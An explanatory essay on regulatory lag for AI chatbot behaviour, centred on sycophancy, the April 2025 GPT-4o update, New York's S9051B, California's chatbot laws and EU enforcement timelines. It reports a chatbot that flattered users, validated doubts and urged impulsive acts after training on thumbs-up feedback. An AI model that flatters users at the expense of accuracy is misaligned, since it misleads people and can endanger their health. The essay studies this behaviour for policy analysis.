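# Can regulation of AI model behaviour keep pace with new models and products?

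## What would it mean for regulation to keep pace with AI?

Model behaviour is the way an AI model tends to respond to its users, including how readily it corrects them, how warmly it praises them and whether it urges them to keep talking. It is distinct from capability, which is what the model can do, so two chatbots of very different ability may flatter their users in exactly the same way. Regulation of model behaviour consists of the laws, agency rules, standards and voluntary commitments that limit the harm such behaviour causes. The central difficulty is that companies can change a chatbot's behaviour much faster than governments can regulate it. A company can change how a chatbot talks within days, by retraining the model or rewriting the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, while a legislature usually takes months or years to pass a law and enforcement starts later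 still.

A behavioural harm is harm that comes from how a model treats its user, such as manipulating them or encouraging them to depend on it. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has felt well for a month and plans to stop taking his blood-pressure tablets. A sycophantic reply congratulates him on listening to his body. A better reply says that he may feel well because of the tablets and should ask his doctor before stopping. Much of a chatbot's training relies on people's ratings, and many people would rate the sycophantic reply higher.

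Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare two replies to the same message and pick the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices, and the developer then adjusts the chatbot so that its replies score well. Some developers also use signals from ordinary users, such as clicks on a thumbs-up button. This process can produce flattery even if nobody wants it. If raters pick the flattering reply in 55 comparisons out of 100, the formula that reward models usually follow scores it about 0.2 points higher than the other reply (the natural logarithm of 55/45). In theory, training then multiplies the odds of the flattering reply by e^(0.2/β), where β is the weight given to keeping the chatbot close to its earlier behaviour. If β is 0.1, the odds rise about sevenfold, and a chatbot that flattered in half of such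 cases before training will flatter in about 88% of them afterwards. Real training seldom reaches this end point, and developers use other signals that discourage flattery. Still, a slight preference for flattery among raters can become a strong tendency in the product. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it flattered users so heavily.

### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

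The pacing problem is the claim that technology changes faster than the law that governs it. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, Marchant (2011) argued that technologies were developing ever faster while legislatures deadlocked, agencies took longer to write rules and courts moved as slowly as ever. This left some problems under outdated frameworks and others with no meaningful regulation.

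Agencies are slow to regulate partly because of what administrative lawyers call ossification. A rule has to survive so many analyses, reviews and probable lawsuits that agencies become reluctant to write or revise one. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) describes officials who draft with imagined litigation in mind. *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks* (Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues, 2025) adds two causes specific to AI. Regulators often know much less about models than developers do, and a model's risks change with how it is used. A customer-service chatbot, for example, poses little danger until people consult it about their mental health. Part of the lag is deliberate. *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1* (Margan) notes that regulators often wait until a technology has found a market and shown its risks, because writing a rule for a product that fails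 is wasted effort.

The image of a race can also mislead. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, objects that it treats law and technology as if each were at a measurable stage of progress, when some inventions (her example is the electric can opener) need no change in the law. The same is presumably true of most new AI models, and a legislature does not fall behind each time a company releases one. It is more useful to say that regulation keeps pace with a behavioural harm if an enforceable rule reaches the harm while it is still occurring and continues to fit as models change.

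Acting earlier often fails to pass that test, for reasons that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in 1980. Early in the life of a technology, when society could still steer it easily, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. The evidence comes later, but Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his warning that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes the difficulty of late control to the constituencies that gather around a technology and want it to continue. Margan's example is Uber, which under its former chief executive Travis Kalanick turned many of its customers into a lobby against restriction.

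Chatbots fit this dilemma only partly. Late changes are technically easy, since a developer can retrain a model in far less time than anyone could rebuild a power station. Demand may still make such changes difficult, because users grow attached to a chatbot's manner and a company that earns more from longer conversations has a reason to defend it. Evidence of harm also looks hard to get. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that the dilemma does not hold in its absolute form, because industrial democracies have managed pollution, civil aviation and even nuclear power fairly well. They succeeded where the mechanism of harm was familiar, or where a few competent operators could build precaution into their equipment and routines. They have done worse where the risk depends heavily on how people respond to a technology, and where the technology's capabilities are diffuse and ill-defined.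 Flattery by a general-purpose chatbot meets both descriptions. For example, whether the reply about the tablets hurts anyone depends on who reads it and what he does next.

To keep technology controllable, Collingridge recommended making decisions that are easy to correct, by keeping several technical options open and avoiding dependence on any one of them. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) applies this idea to law, recommending that regulators of emerging technologies by default review and update their rules as they learn.

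### Five intervals between a harm and its remedy

How easily a regulator can correct a rule depends on what kind of rule it is.

- A statute is a law that a legislature passes and that only a legislature can amend.
- A delegated rule is one that an agency or official writes under a power that a statute grants.
- A technical standard sets out tests, measurements or procedures, usually by agreement among experts in a standards body.
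- A code of practice lists detailed commitments, often with industry's help in the drafting, that show how a company can meet a legal duty.
- Soft law covers guidelines, pledges and voluntary standards that no court enforces directly.

Regulatory lag is the time between the appearance of a harm and an enforceable rule that addresses it. It breaks into five intervals. Officials have to recognise the harm; a legislature has to enact a law; an agency or standards body has to write the detailed rules; companies get a period in which to comply; and an authority has to acquire and use the power to enforce. The total lag is the sum:

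L = recognition + enactment + detailed rules + compliance + enforcement

The number of releases that pass before the rule takes effect is N = L / c, where c is the release cycle, the time between one model or update and the next from the same company. Where two intervals overlap, the shared months count only once.

The European Union's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, gives an idea of how long regulation can take. Its duties for general-purpose models cover matters such as transparency, copyright and security rather than flattery, so it is an example only of regulatory speed. One starting point is the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, after which the EU hurried its negotiations to cover the models underneath such products, as Currie and colleagues recount. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to the European Commission. A code of practice and official guidelines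 followed a week apart in July 2025, as The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported, only weeks before the duties began to apply on 2 August. The Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

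| Period | Intervals covered | Length |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's release (November 2022) to the Act's entry into force (August 2024) | Recognition and enactment | 20 months |
| Entry into force to the start of the duties (August 2025) | Detailed rules and compliance, side by side | 12 months |
| Start of the duties to the start of enforcement powers (August 2026) | Enforcement | 12 months |
| Total | | 44 months |

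In 44 months, a company that releases a model every six months will release about seven, one that releases every three months about 15, and one that releases monthly 44. The 44 months is probably an underestimate, because the EU was already negotiating the Act when ChatGPT appeared and because a first fine comes later than the power to impose one. The wait can also grow after a law has passed. In June 2026 the European Parliament adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that moved some of the Act's later dates. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes more cosmetic than real and thinks the EU mainly gave itself more time.

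The formula also shows why faster lawmaking may not be enough. If a legislature halves its lag while companies halve their release cycle, N stays the same.

### Late, obsolete and misaimed rules

N is the number of models that people used before anyone could enforce the rule. A rule with a high N is late but not necessarily wrong. People who complain that law has fallen behind technology often confuse three different failures.

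A late rule fits the harm but arrives after the harm has begun. *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives the example of car exhaust. Millions of dirty cars were on the road before governments began to clean them up, and people breathed bad air in the meantime. The rules eventually caught up and worked, so a faster process would have fixed the problem.

A rule is obsolete when it once fitted its subject but no longer does. The introduction to Marchant, Allenby and Herkert's *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011) gives an example from American air pollution law. In 1990 Congress tied a graduated set of duties to the existing limit for ozone, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that limit periodically. The agency changed the limit in 1997, and the duties no longer made sense. Legislating faster would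 not have helped, because the problem was that the statute had no way to adjust the duties when the limit changed.

A rule can arrive promptly and still cover the wrong conduct. It may cover too little. Bennett Moses notes that the Americans with Disabilities Act protected workers with a present impairment but probably not those an employer rejected because a genetic test predicted a future one. It may also cover too much. Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986 to catch hackers and widened it ten years later to almost any computer on the internet. By then, Dickinson observes, its wording could make it an offence for an employee to check personal email at work, and the Supreme Court did not narrow it until 2021. Rules for chatbots risk covering too little. The AI Act, as Currie and colleagues summarise it, requires a chatbot to disclose that it is an AI unless this is obvious,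 and that duty could stay current for decades without making any chatbot less sycophantic.

The categories sometimes overlap. Congress wrote the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 to compensate copyright owners for digital copying, which at the time meant digital tape. Copying then moved to the internet, and the Act, though still in force, did not cover most of it. Bennett Moses classifies this as obsolescence but adds that it has the same practical effect as a rule that covers too little.

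### What the rule names

How long a rule lasts depends largely on whether it specifies a technology, a level of performance or a broader goal. Bennett Moses uses car brakes as an example. A law could require every car to have anti-lock brakes, which would tie the law to one device. It could instead require every car to stop within a certain distance on a wet road. That would allow any braking system that met the standard, but it would still prohibit a future car that protected people in some other way. Or the law could order everyone to preserve human life, which would never become outdated but would be too vague for engineers to follow. She advises basing the law on the highest-level goal that still works in practice.

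A rule about sycophancy could be written at similar levels of generality. The most specific law might forbid developers to train on thumbs-up clicks. A developer could comply but infer approval from how long people keep talking, and the flattery would continue. A more general law might prohibit chatbots from endorsing a user's false belief just because the user holds it. Because this law mentions no training method, it would still apply to a model that works quite differently inside, as long as people converse with it. The most general rule, a duty to serve the user's interests, would last longest but leave the most room for dispute in court.

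How long a rule continues to apply can depend heavily on whether it names a technique or a behaviour. Suppose, using invented figures, that each new release has a 10% chance of abandoning the technique named in one rule and a 1% chance of making the behaviour named in another irrelevant. If releases are independent, the first rule has about a 21% chance of still applying after 15 releases (0.9 to the power of 15), and the second about 86%.

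Broad rules can be harder to apply than specific ones. Dickinson, drawing on the legal economist Louis Kaplow, contrasts a posted speed limit with a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed. The posted limit takes more work to set but is then easy to obey, whereas the ban is quick to write but leaves drivers and courts to work out its meaning case by case. Dickinson prefers broad standards where facts change quickly. He also argues that general law already covers most new harms, so legislatures should rarely pass new laws in response to new technology. A rule that names a behaviour, such as flattery, goes out of date less easily, but someone still has to decide what counts as flattery.

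Size thresholds go out of date in a different way, because they stay fixed while AI development advances. The AI Act measures size by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Article 51, in the text on ai-act-law.eu, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and that presumption can bring stricter duties. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) put the number of public models above the threshold at about 30 in April 2025 and forecast 165 by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306. A threshold meant for a few exceptional models would then cover many. It may also miss capable models, because better training methods let developers reach a given level of ability with less computation. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) predicts that any fixed threshold will go out of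 date for this reason. For sycophancy, size is a poor measure even when the threshold is new, since a small companion chatbot can flatter as well as a large one.

The drafters of the AI Act foresaw that the threshold would become outdated, so Article 51 directs the Commission to amend it by delegated act, without a new statute, when the state of the art requires it. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the threshold still reflected the technology of 2023 and that tens of models were likely to pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

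## How fast did companies and lawmakers respond to sycophantic chatbots?

OpenAI took about four days to withdraw the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter users. A New York law that bans chatbots from flattering minors takes effect on 1 January 2027, 616 days after the update. Nearly half of that time passed before anyone introduced the bill. Two other American laws on chatbots took effect much sooner, but their drafters were concerned with other harms, and neither restricts flattery.

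### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing the update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fuller of the company's two accounts, says the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced their negative emotions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the company's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

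The fault came from training. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which score each reply on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like it. The weight of each signal affects how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the combination of this and other changes weakened its primary signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

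An example with invented figures shows how an extra signal can do this. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid reply 0.3 points above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply 0.5 points above the candid one. If the primary signal carries 80% of the weight and the thumbs signal 20%, the candid reply scores 0.14 points higher overall (0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.5). If each carries half, the flattering reply scores 0.10 points higher. Once the thumbs signal has more than 37.5% of the weight, training favours the flattering reply, even though the primary signal's scores haven't changed.

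OpenAI first gave a simpler explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In its second account, it added that the update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and brought in newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. Because OpenAI tests many adjustments separately before combining them, a fault that arises only from the combination can go unnoticed until late in the process.

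The combined model then went through several more checks, none of which stopped its launch. Automated tests on fixed sets of questions gave good results but did not measure sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, although OpenAI also tested answers on subjects such as suicide and health. In a trial with a small share of real users, people seemed to like the new version. That trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks that had helped cause the problem, so it was poorly suited to revealing it.

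The only warning came from some of OpenAI's expert testers, who reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though the company had not asked them to look for sycophancy. Managers chose to trust the favourable numbers over these impressions and launched the model. OpenAI later said this was "the wrong call".

OpenAI responded quickly, with a partial fix about two days after the full release and a complete rollback after about four. It watched early use over the weekend and by Sunday 27 April had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it removed much of the problem by rewriting the chatbot's standing instructions, known as the system prompt. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

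OpenAI could act this quickly because the fault was obvious enough for users to notice within a weekend, and because it had an earlier version ready to restore. Neither would be true if a model became more flattering gradually over several updates. The rollback also removed only the sudden increase in sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before April, so the restored version was probably still somewhat sycophantic.

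OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch. These commitments were voluntary, so the company was free to revise them.

### The first laws dealt with other harms

New York legislators acted within two weeks of the update, but not because of it. On 8 May 2025 they passed a state budget that contained new rules for AI (WSKG, 2025), including a law on companion chatbots, which offer continuing social or emotional interaction. The budget had been due on 1 April, and Governor Kathy Hochul had worked with legislators to include the AI measures. Pluribus News described New York as the first state to enact rules for companion chatbots, and noted that legislators in California, Minnesota, New Hampshire and North Carolina had already introduced chatbot bills that year.

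The New York law came into force on 5 November 2025. It mainly requires operators to have a protocol for detecting when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to self-harm, and for referring that user to a crisis service (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025). Operators must also remind users that they are not talking to a person. Penalties can reach $15,000 a day, according to Mitrani's *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*.

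A chatbot could meet all these requirements and still praise every idea its user had. Like the AI Act's disclosure duty, the law covered too little to remedy sycophancy, though that doesn't make it a bad law on suicide.

California passed a similar law, SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025. It took effect in January 2026, according to Bacal in *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws*. Operators must disclose that a companion chatbot is an AI where a reasonable person might be misled, and must maintain procedures against content that encourages suicide or self-harm. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also suggest a break every three hours and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit content. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

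The California legislature considered stronger measures in the same session. An early draft of SB 243 required outside audits, but legislators removed that clause before the bill passed, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have kept companion chatbots from minors unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm and other dangerous behaviour. He thought its prohibitions were so broad that they might amount to a ban on the products.

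California lawmakers were by then familiar with concerns about sycophancy. A California Legislature analysis of the vetoed bill described "sycophancy", chatbots' tendency to appease users, as a key concern. It also quoted Newsom's promise to develop another bill the following year. The delay in California therefore came more from disagreement about how far a law should go than from ignorance of the problem.

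### The laws that name flattery

China was quicker than New York to write a rule against the behaviour itself. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft interim measures on human-like AI services in December 2025. The measures took effect about seven months later, on 15 July 2026, 446 days after the GPT-4o update. They bar providers from catering excessively to users. Because they are administrative rules, they did not need a legislature's approval.

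In New York, Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced a second chatbot bill, S9051, on 27 January 2026. She developed it with the state attorney general's office and the advocacy group Common Sense Media, according to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill*. The bill cleared its first committee on 25 February. Both chambers had passed it by 5 June, when Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026) reported a unanimous vote in the Assembly. Governor Hochul signed the final version, S9051B, on 28 October. The bill spent 129 days in the legislature and another 145 waiting for her signature.

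The five intervals of regulatory lag, applied to this law, add up as follows.

| Interval | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | GPT-4o update (25 April 2025) to the bill's introduction (27 January 2026) | 277 |
| Enactment | Introduction to signature (28 October 2026) | 274 |
| Detailed rules | None needed before the law starts | 0 |
| Compliance | Signature to start (1 January 2027) | 65 |
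| Enforcement | The attorney general can sue from the first day | 0 |
| Total | | 616 |

New York's total is about 20 months, less than half of the AI Act's 44. Most of the difference came after enactment, when the EU allowed two years and New York allowed 65 days. The drafters avoided waiting for detailed rules by putting temporary age-check requirements in the statute, which apply until the attorney general issues regulations. LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, called the 65 days a short turnaround for companies. That is probably long enough to change how a model talks, given what OpenAI did in a weekend, but building several ways to check a user's age may take longer.

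The start date is slightly uncertain. The bill's text, the Associated Press and *Newsday* all give 1 January 2027, but Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) mentions a news report that gave 1 June and warns that the governor's approval memo might change the date. A June start would raise the total to 767 days.

The table does not show that the GPT-4o update led to the bill, so the 277 days of recognition should be read with care. Yanes (2026) reported in *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* that Hochul spoke of "too many tragic incidents" when she signed it. The bill's supporters included parents whose son had died by suicide. Sycophancy seems to have entered the law as part of a response to deaths among young users. If it had only given millions of people slightly worse advice, legislators might have taken much longer to sponsor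 a bill.

### What New York and California now require

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (S9051B, 2026) lists twelve kinds of "unsafe AI companion features" that operators may not offer to minors. Paragraph (d) covers outputs that "engage in flattery or sycophancy with the user". Other paragraphs cover chatbots that claim to be human or to have feelings, encourage users to keep conversations secret, or put prolonging engagement ahead of their own safety rules. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 for each violation.

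The law applies to any generative AI system that holds a conversation and adapts its replies to the user, not only to products sold as companions. It exempts customer service bots, systems that businesses use internally, and some research and technical tools that cannot operate outside their purpose. The ordinary version of ChatGPT appears to be covered, although no court has ruled on this.

Adults are affected too. An operator may provide the listed features only if it has used an approved method to establish that the user is not a minor, and a user's own statement that he is an adult does not count. A chatbot therefore may not flatter an adult in New York until its operator has checked his age, after which it may flatter him without restriction.

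The ban on flattery grew broader as the bill advanced. A draft published by the New York State Senate covered only outputs that "prioritize flattery or sycophancy with the user over the user's safety". That wording would have barred a chatbot from congratulating a teenager on stopping her medication, but allowed it to tell her that a clumsy poem was brilliant. The enacted text appears to forbid both, but it does not define flattery or sycophancy or specify how to measure them.

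This vagueness is the law's main weakness. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told the Associated Press that it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Her organisation's example is a chatbot that tells a child, "I'm proud of you for telling me that." The remark could be flattery or what a sensible adult would say to a child who has just disclosed something painful.

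The text also refers to features that produce the listed behaviour "at any point" in an interaction. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) discusses the Future of Privacy Forum's concern that a single unexpected reply might make an operator liable. Suppose that minors in New York receive a million replies a day from one chatbot and that one reply in 10,000 is sycophantic. If a court treated each sycophantic reply as a violation, there would be 100 violations a day, with a maximum penalty of $2.5 million. A court might well read the law less severely, but because chance affects a model's replies, the operator cannot guarantee that none will be sycophantic.

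In May 2026, The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) A.10379A (Bores)* (2026) urged legislators to let the 2025 companion law work before passing another. This is a poor argument where sycophancy is concerned, because the earlier law does not address it, so its results would have revealed little about whether a ban on flattery was necessary. The Council had more success with its objection that the bill would let private individuals sue for punitive damages. The enacted law leaves enforcement to the attorney general.

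Newsom signed California's second law, SB 1119, in September 2026, eleven months after SB 243. According to Levy, it requires chatbot developers to assess the risks that their models pose to children, show how they tried to remove those risks and submit to an independent audit. Legislators had struck the idea of an audit from SB 243 a year earlier. Brinsa adds that operators must generally take "reasonable measures" against harmful behaviour.

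In California, a company that tries in good faith to comply can point to its assessments and precautions in its defence, even if its chatbot occasionally flatters a child. The company has no such defence in New York, because the rule there concerns what the chatbot said. That makes the New York rule harder to satisfy with paperwork, but the California rule is better suited to a system whose individual replies nobody can predict.

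### How many updates came first

In May 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching the model in ChatGPT a year earlier, or roughly one every ten weeks. At that pace, the company would make about nine such updates in the 616 days before S9051B takes effect.

| Rule | In force | Days after the GPT-4o update | Updates at one every ten weeks | Restricts flattery |
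|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's first companion law | 5 November 2025 | 194 | 3 | No |
| California's SB 243 | January 2026 | about 250 | 4 | No |
| China's interim measures | 15 July 2026 | 446 | 6 | Yes |
| New York's S9051B | 1 January 2027 | 616 | 9 | Yes, towards minors and users of unchecked age |

The update figures are estimates based on OpenAI's pace in 2024 and 2025. They leave out entirely new models and smaller changes, such as a rewritten system prompt. At one release a month, the figure for S9051B would be about 20.

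Hochul signed New York's second companion law about 18 months after the state's first, and California followed SB 243 with SB 1119 after eleven months. That is fast for legislation, and in both states the second law covered matters the first had omitted. But a company that updated its model every ten weeks would do so about five times between California's two laws and eight times between New York's.

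S9051B will still be relevant when it takes effect because it covers a behaviour rather than a training method. It will apply to the ninth update just as it would have applied to the first.

### State laws and the federal order

Many other states considered chatbot bills once the first laws were in place. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), which advises the state legislature, counted about 100 chatbot bills in 34 states during 2026. Sixteen had become law by the end of July. Congress had enacted none, although the House had passed a bill that would require chatbots to disclose that they are not human and remind minors to take breaks.

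States moved faster by copying SB 243, which saved them much of the time needed to write a bill. Bills in Connecticut, Colorado, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Oregon and Washington followed it, and most of the proposals that JCOTS reviewed had the same basic contents: notices that the chatbot is not human, protocols for users in crisis, reports by operators, and stricter protections for minors. Some of the protections for minors restrict manipulative design, which might include flattery. But the core of SB 243 does not address sycophancy, and states that adopted only that core copied this limit.

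The states did this against the federal government's wishes. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reported that President Donald Trump signed an executive order intended to override state AI laws in December 2025, about a week before Hochul signed a separate law on the safety of advanced models. The order exempted "child safety protections". According to JCOTS, several states focused on minors for this reason, and ten of the new laws contained provisions specifically for them.

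The order therefore seems to have influenced whom the laws protect more than how many of them passed. Limiting protection by age is a poor fit for sycophancy, because the GPT-4o update flattered users of every age and JCOTS found documented emotional harm among adults as well as minors. JCOTS recommended that Virginia require every chatbot to give all users a default version with limited sycophancy, and make people open an account before they can switch to another version. That rule would protect the man with the blood-pressure tablets, whereas S9051B would stop protecting him once he proved his age.

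JCOTS found little scientific support so far for a general causal link between particular design features and emotional harm, although a growing number of studies report a correlation. It still recommended legislation, partly because social media companies' voluntary commitments had done little to prevent harm and partly because better evidence will not appear unless the law requires companies to disclose more. Legislators in New York and California chose to act at this early stage of Collingridge's dilemma, while evidence is still limited.

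### What a law could have changed in April 2025

If S9051B had been in force when OpenAI released the update, the attorney general could not have prepared a lawsuit in the four days before the company withdrew the update. The law could only have made a difference earlier, at the meeting where managers weighed their testers' doubts against the favourable user data. A possible penalty for every violation would have made flattery a legal risk as well as a question of product quality, giving OpenAI good reason to test for sycophancy before the launch.

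An obligation like the one in SB 1119 might have worked more directly, since OpenAI's failure was largely that it did not check for sycophancy before release. The company had research projects on related problems such as emotional reliance, but had not made them part of its release process. A required risk assessment would have made OpenAI consider sycophancy in advance, provided that someone thought to list it as a risk. An auditor could also have checked afterwards whether OpenAI kept its promise to test for sycophancy, which the rollback itself did not oblige it to do.

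Companies can fix a known fault far faster than any legislature can ban it, but the law can require them to look for faults and to make sure their fixes last through later updates.

Whether the new laws will have this effect is still largely unknown. S9051B has not yet taken effect, and at the end of October Bot Mutiny had found no regulation, enforcement action or court decision under it. Eight states sued OpenAI that month over harm to children and deception of adults, but they relied on older consumer protection laws. JCOTS expects enforcement of the chatbot laws to be difficult everywhere, because attorneys general are often short of staff and money. The first annual reports under SB 243 are due from 1 July 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. These reports will record how often operators activated their suicide protocols,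 which will not show whether chatbots have become less sycophantic.

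## How far did the law lag behind online platforms?

Three of the main efforts to make online platforms safer took between five and seven years from a first official step to a binding duty or a fine. The delays came at different stages. An American agency spent six years revising one rule, Britain spent four and a half years passing a statute, and the EU legislated fairly quickly but took more than two years to fine anyone. Several American states also passed laws, but federal judges blocked them. By comparison, New York's ban on chatbot flattery took about 20 months from the update that exposed the problem.

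| Law | Start and end of the count | Total | Longest interval | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revision of the US children's privacy rule | Review opens (2019) to compliance deadline (April 2026) | about 7 years | Detailed rules, about 6 years | Slow agency procedure |
| UK Online Safety Act | White paper (April 2019) to first fine (October 2025) | 78 months | Enactment, 54 months | Political disagreement |
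| EU Digital Services Act | Proposal (December 2020) to first fine (December 2025) | 60 months | Enforcement, 27 months | Thin enforcement |
| Florida's law on children's accounts | Signature (March 2024) to appeal ruling (October 2026) | 31 months | Enforcement | Constitutional litigation |

These counts leave out the time it took to recognise the harm, because people still disagree about when social media began to harm its users and how badly. That interval may well have been the longest. Infinite scroll, which keeps loading new posts as the user moves down the page, dates from about 2006, and the EU did not formally object to it until 2026. Fast-moving technology does not explain that delay well, since the feature hardly changed in those 20 years. Lobbying probably lengthened some of the intervals, but there are rarely dates that show by how much.

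### Six years to revise a children's privacy rule

Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) in 1998. It restricts what websites and apps may collect from children under 13, and it lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) write and revise the detailed rule without a new statute. The FTC amended that rule in January 2013 and not again until 2025. In between, TikTok launched and became one of the most popular apps among children.

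The FTC began reviewing the COPPA Rule in 2019, according to Alston & Bird's *FTC Publishes Amendments to COPPA Rule*. It published a proposal only in December 2023, more than four years into a six-year process (Jones Day, *FTC Finalizes Amendments to the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act Rule*, 2025). The agency approved the final text on 16 January 2025. Four days later President Trump took office and froze the publication of new rules until his own appointees had reviewed them. Keller and Heckman (2025) describe the version published on 22 April as substantively the same, so the change of government delayed it by 96 days but altered little in it. Companies then had another year to comply with most of the rule.

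The speed of technology caused little of this lag. One of the main changes requires companies to get a parent's separate consent before using a child's data for targeted advertising, which was already common in 2013. The revised rule covers how companies handle children's data rather than how they design their products, so an app can comply and still keep a ten-year-old scrolling past midnight. The rule also doesn't protect anyone aged 13 or older.

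### The Online Safety Act

The British government proposed a legal duty of care for online platforms in a white paper of April 2019. Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023, after ministers had redrafted it several times, partly because they could not decide how far platforms should have to act against legal but harmful content. The Act had little immediate effect. Linklaters' *The first (proper) year of the UK’s Online Safety Act #1* dates its real start to 2025, when the regulator, Ofcom, published the guidance specifying what companies had to do. Duties on illegal material took effect that March, and duties to protect children followed in July.

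Ofcom was quick once it had the power to act. By October 2025 it had opened 21 investigations covering 69 sites and apps (SCL's *Ofcom issues update on Online Safety Act investigations*, 2025). It announced an investigation of 4chan, an anonymous message board, on 10 June 2025 and fined the site £20,000 125 days later, on 13 October (Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications issued ruling in its investigation into 4chan Community Support*). In March 2026 Ofcom fined the site a further £450,000 for failing to keep children away from pornography (RPC's *Ofcom fines 4chan for breaches of Online Safety Act*). Neither fine shows how fast Ofcom could act against a company with the money and motive to fight for years.

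It is also unclear whether the law, which took six years to arrive, is working. Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023* reports that Ofcom found no significant change in the nine months after the children's duties began and called this "concerning". Nine months is a short time in which to judge the law, but the government already plans to go further and ban under-16s from social media.

### The Digital Services Act

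The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" that their services create. The Commission proposed it on 15 December 2020 (VLAIO's *Digital Services Act*), and the Council and Parliament signed it 22 months later, on 19 October 2022 (Council of the EU's *Timeline*). The Commission designated the first group of very large platforms in April 2023 and gave them four months to comply. It first fined one of them on 5 December 2025, 27 months after that deadline. Counting from July 2019, when the Commission announced the law according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *EU* (2022), lawmaking took 39 months, which is longer than the gap between the compliance deadline and the first fine.

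The first fine, €120 million for Elon Musk's platform X, was for three breaches of transparency rules: misleading blue checkmarks, a poor database of advertisements, and barriers to researchers (Chan, 2025, *EU fines Elon Musk's X 120 million euros*). It had nothing to do with children or compulsive use. X has appealed (Slaughter and May, *European Commission fines Temu*).

Several things slowed enforcement. The DSA sets no deadline for an investigation, as Silicon Republic pointed out when the Commission opened the case against X. The Commission was still recruiting in 2024, when it hired 51 people for DSA work and opened nine formal proceedings, according to Euronews (2025). Meta, TikTok and Google sued over the fees that pay for their supervision, and by September 2024 five platforms had challenged their designation (Cullen International (2024)). National regulators, who handle the smaller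 platforms, were further behind. Car (2024), writing for the European Parliament's research service, said their enforcement was "very limited" because governments had been late to implement the law. The American government added political pressure, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio described the fine on X as an attack on the American people.

Enforcement has since picked up. The European Commission's log, updated on 6 November 2026, lists two more fines, €200 million for the shopping platform Temu and €550 million for AliExpress. The three cases took 574, 718 and 858 days from formal opening to fine, about two years on average. These figures now matter for chatbots because the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. At OpenAI's earlier pace of one personality update every ten weeks, a case of average length would span about ten updates.

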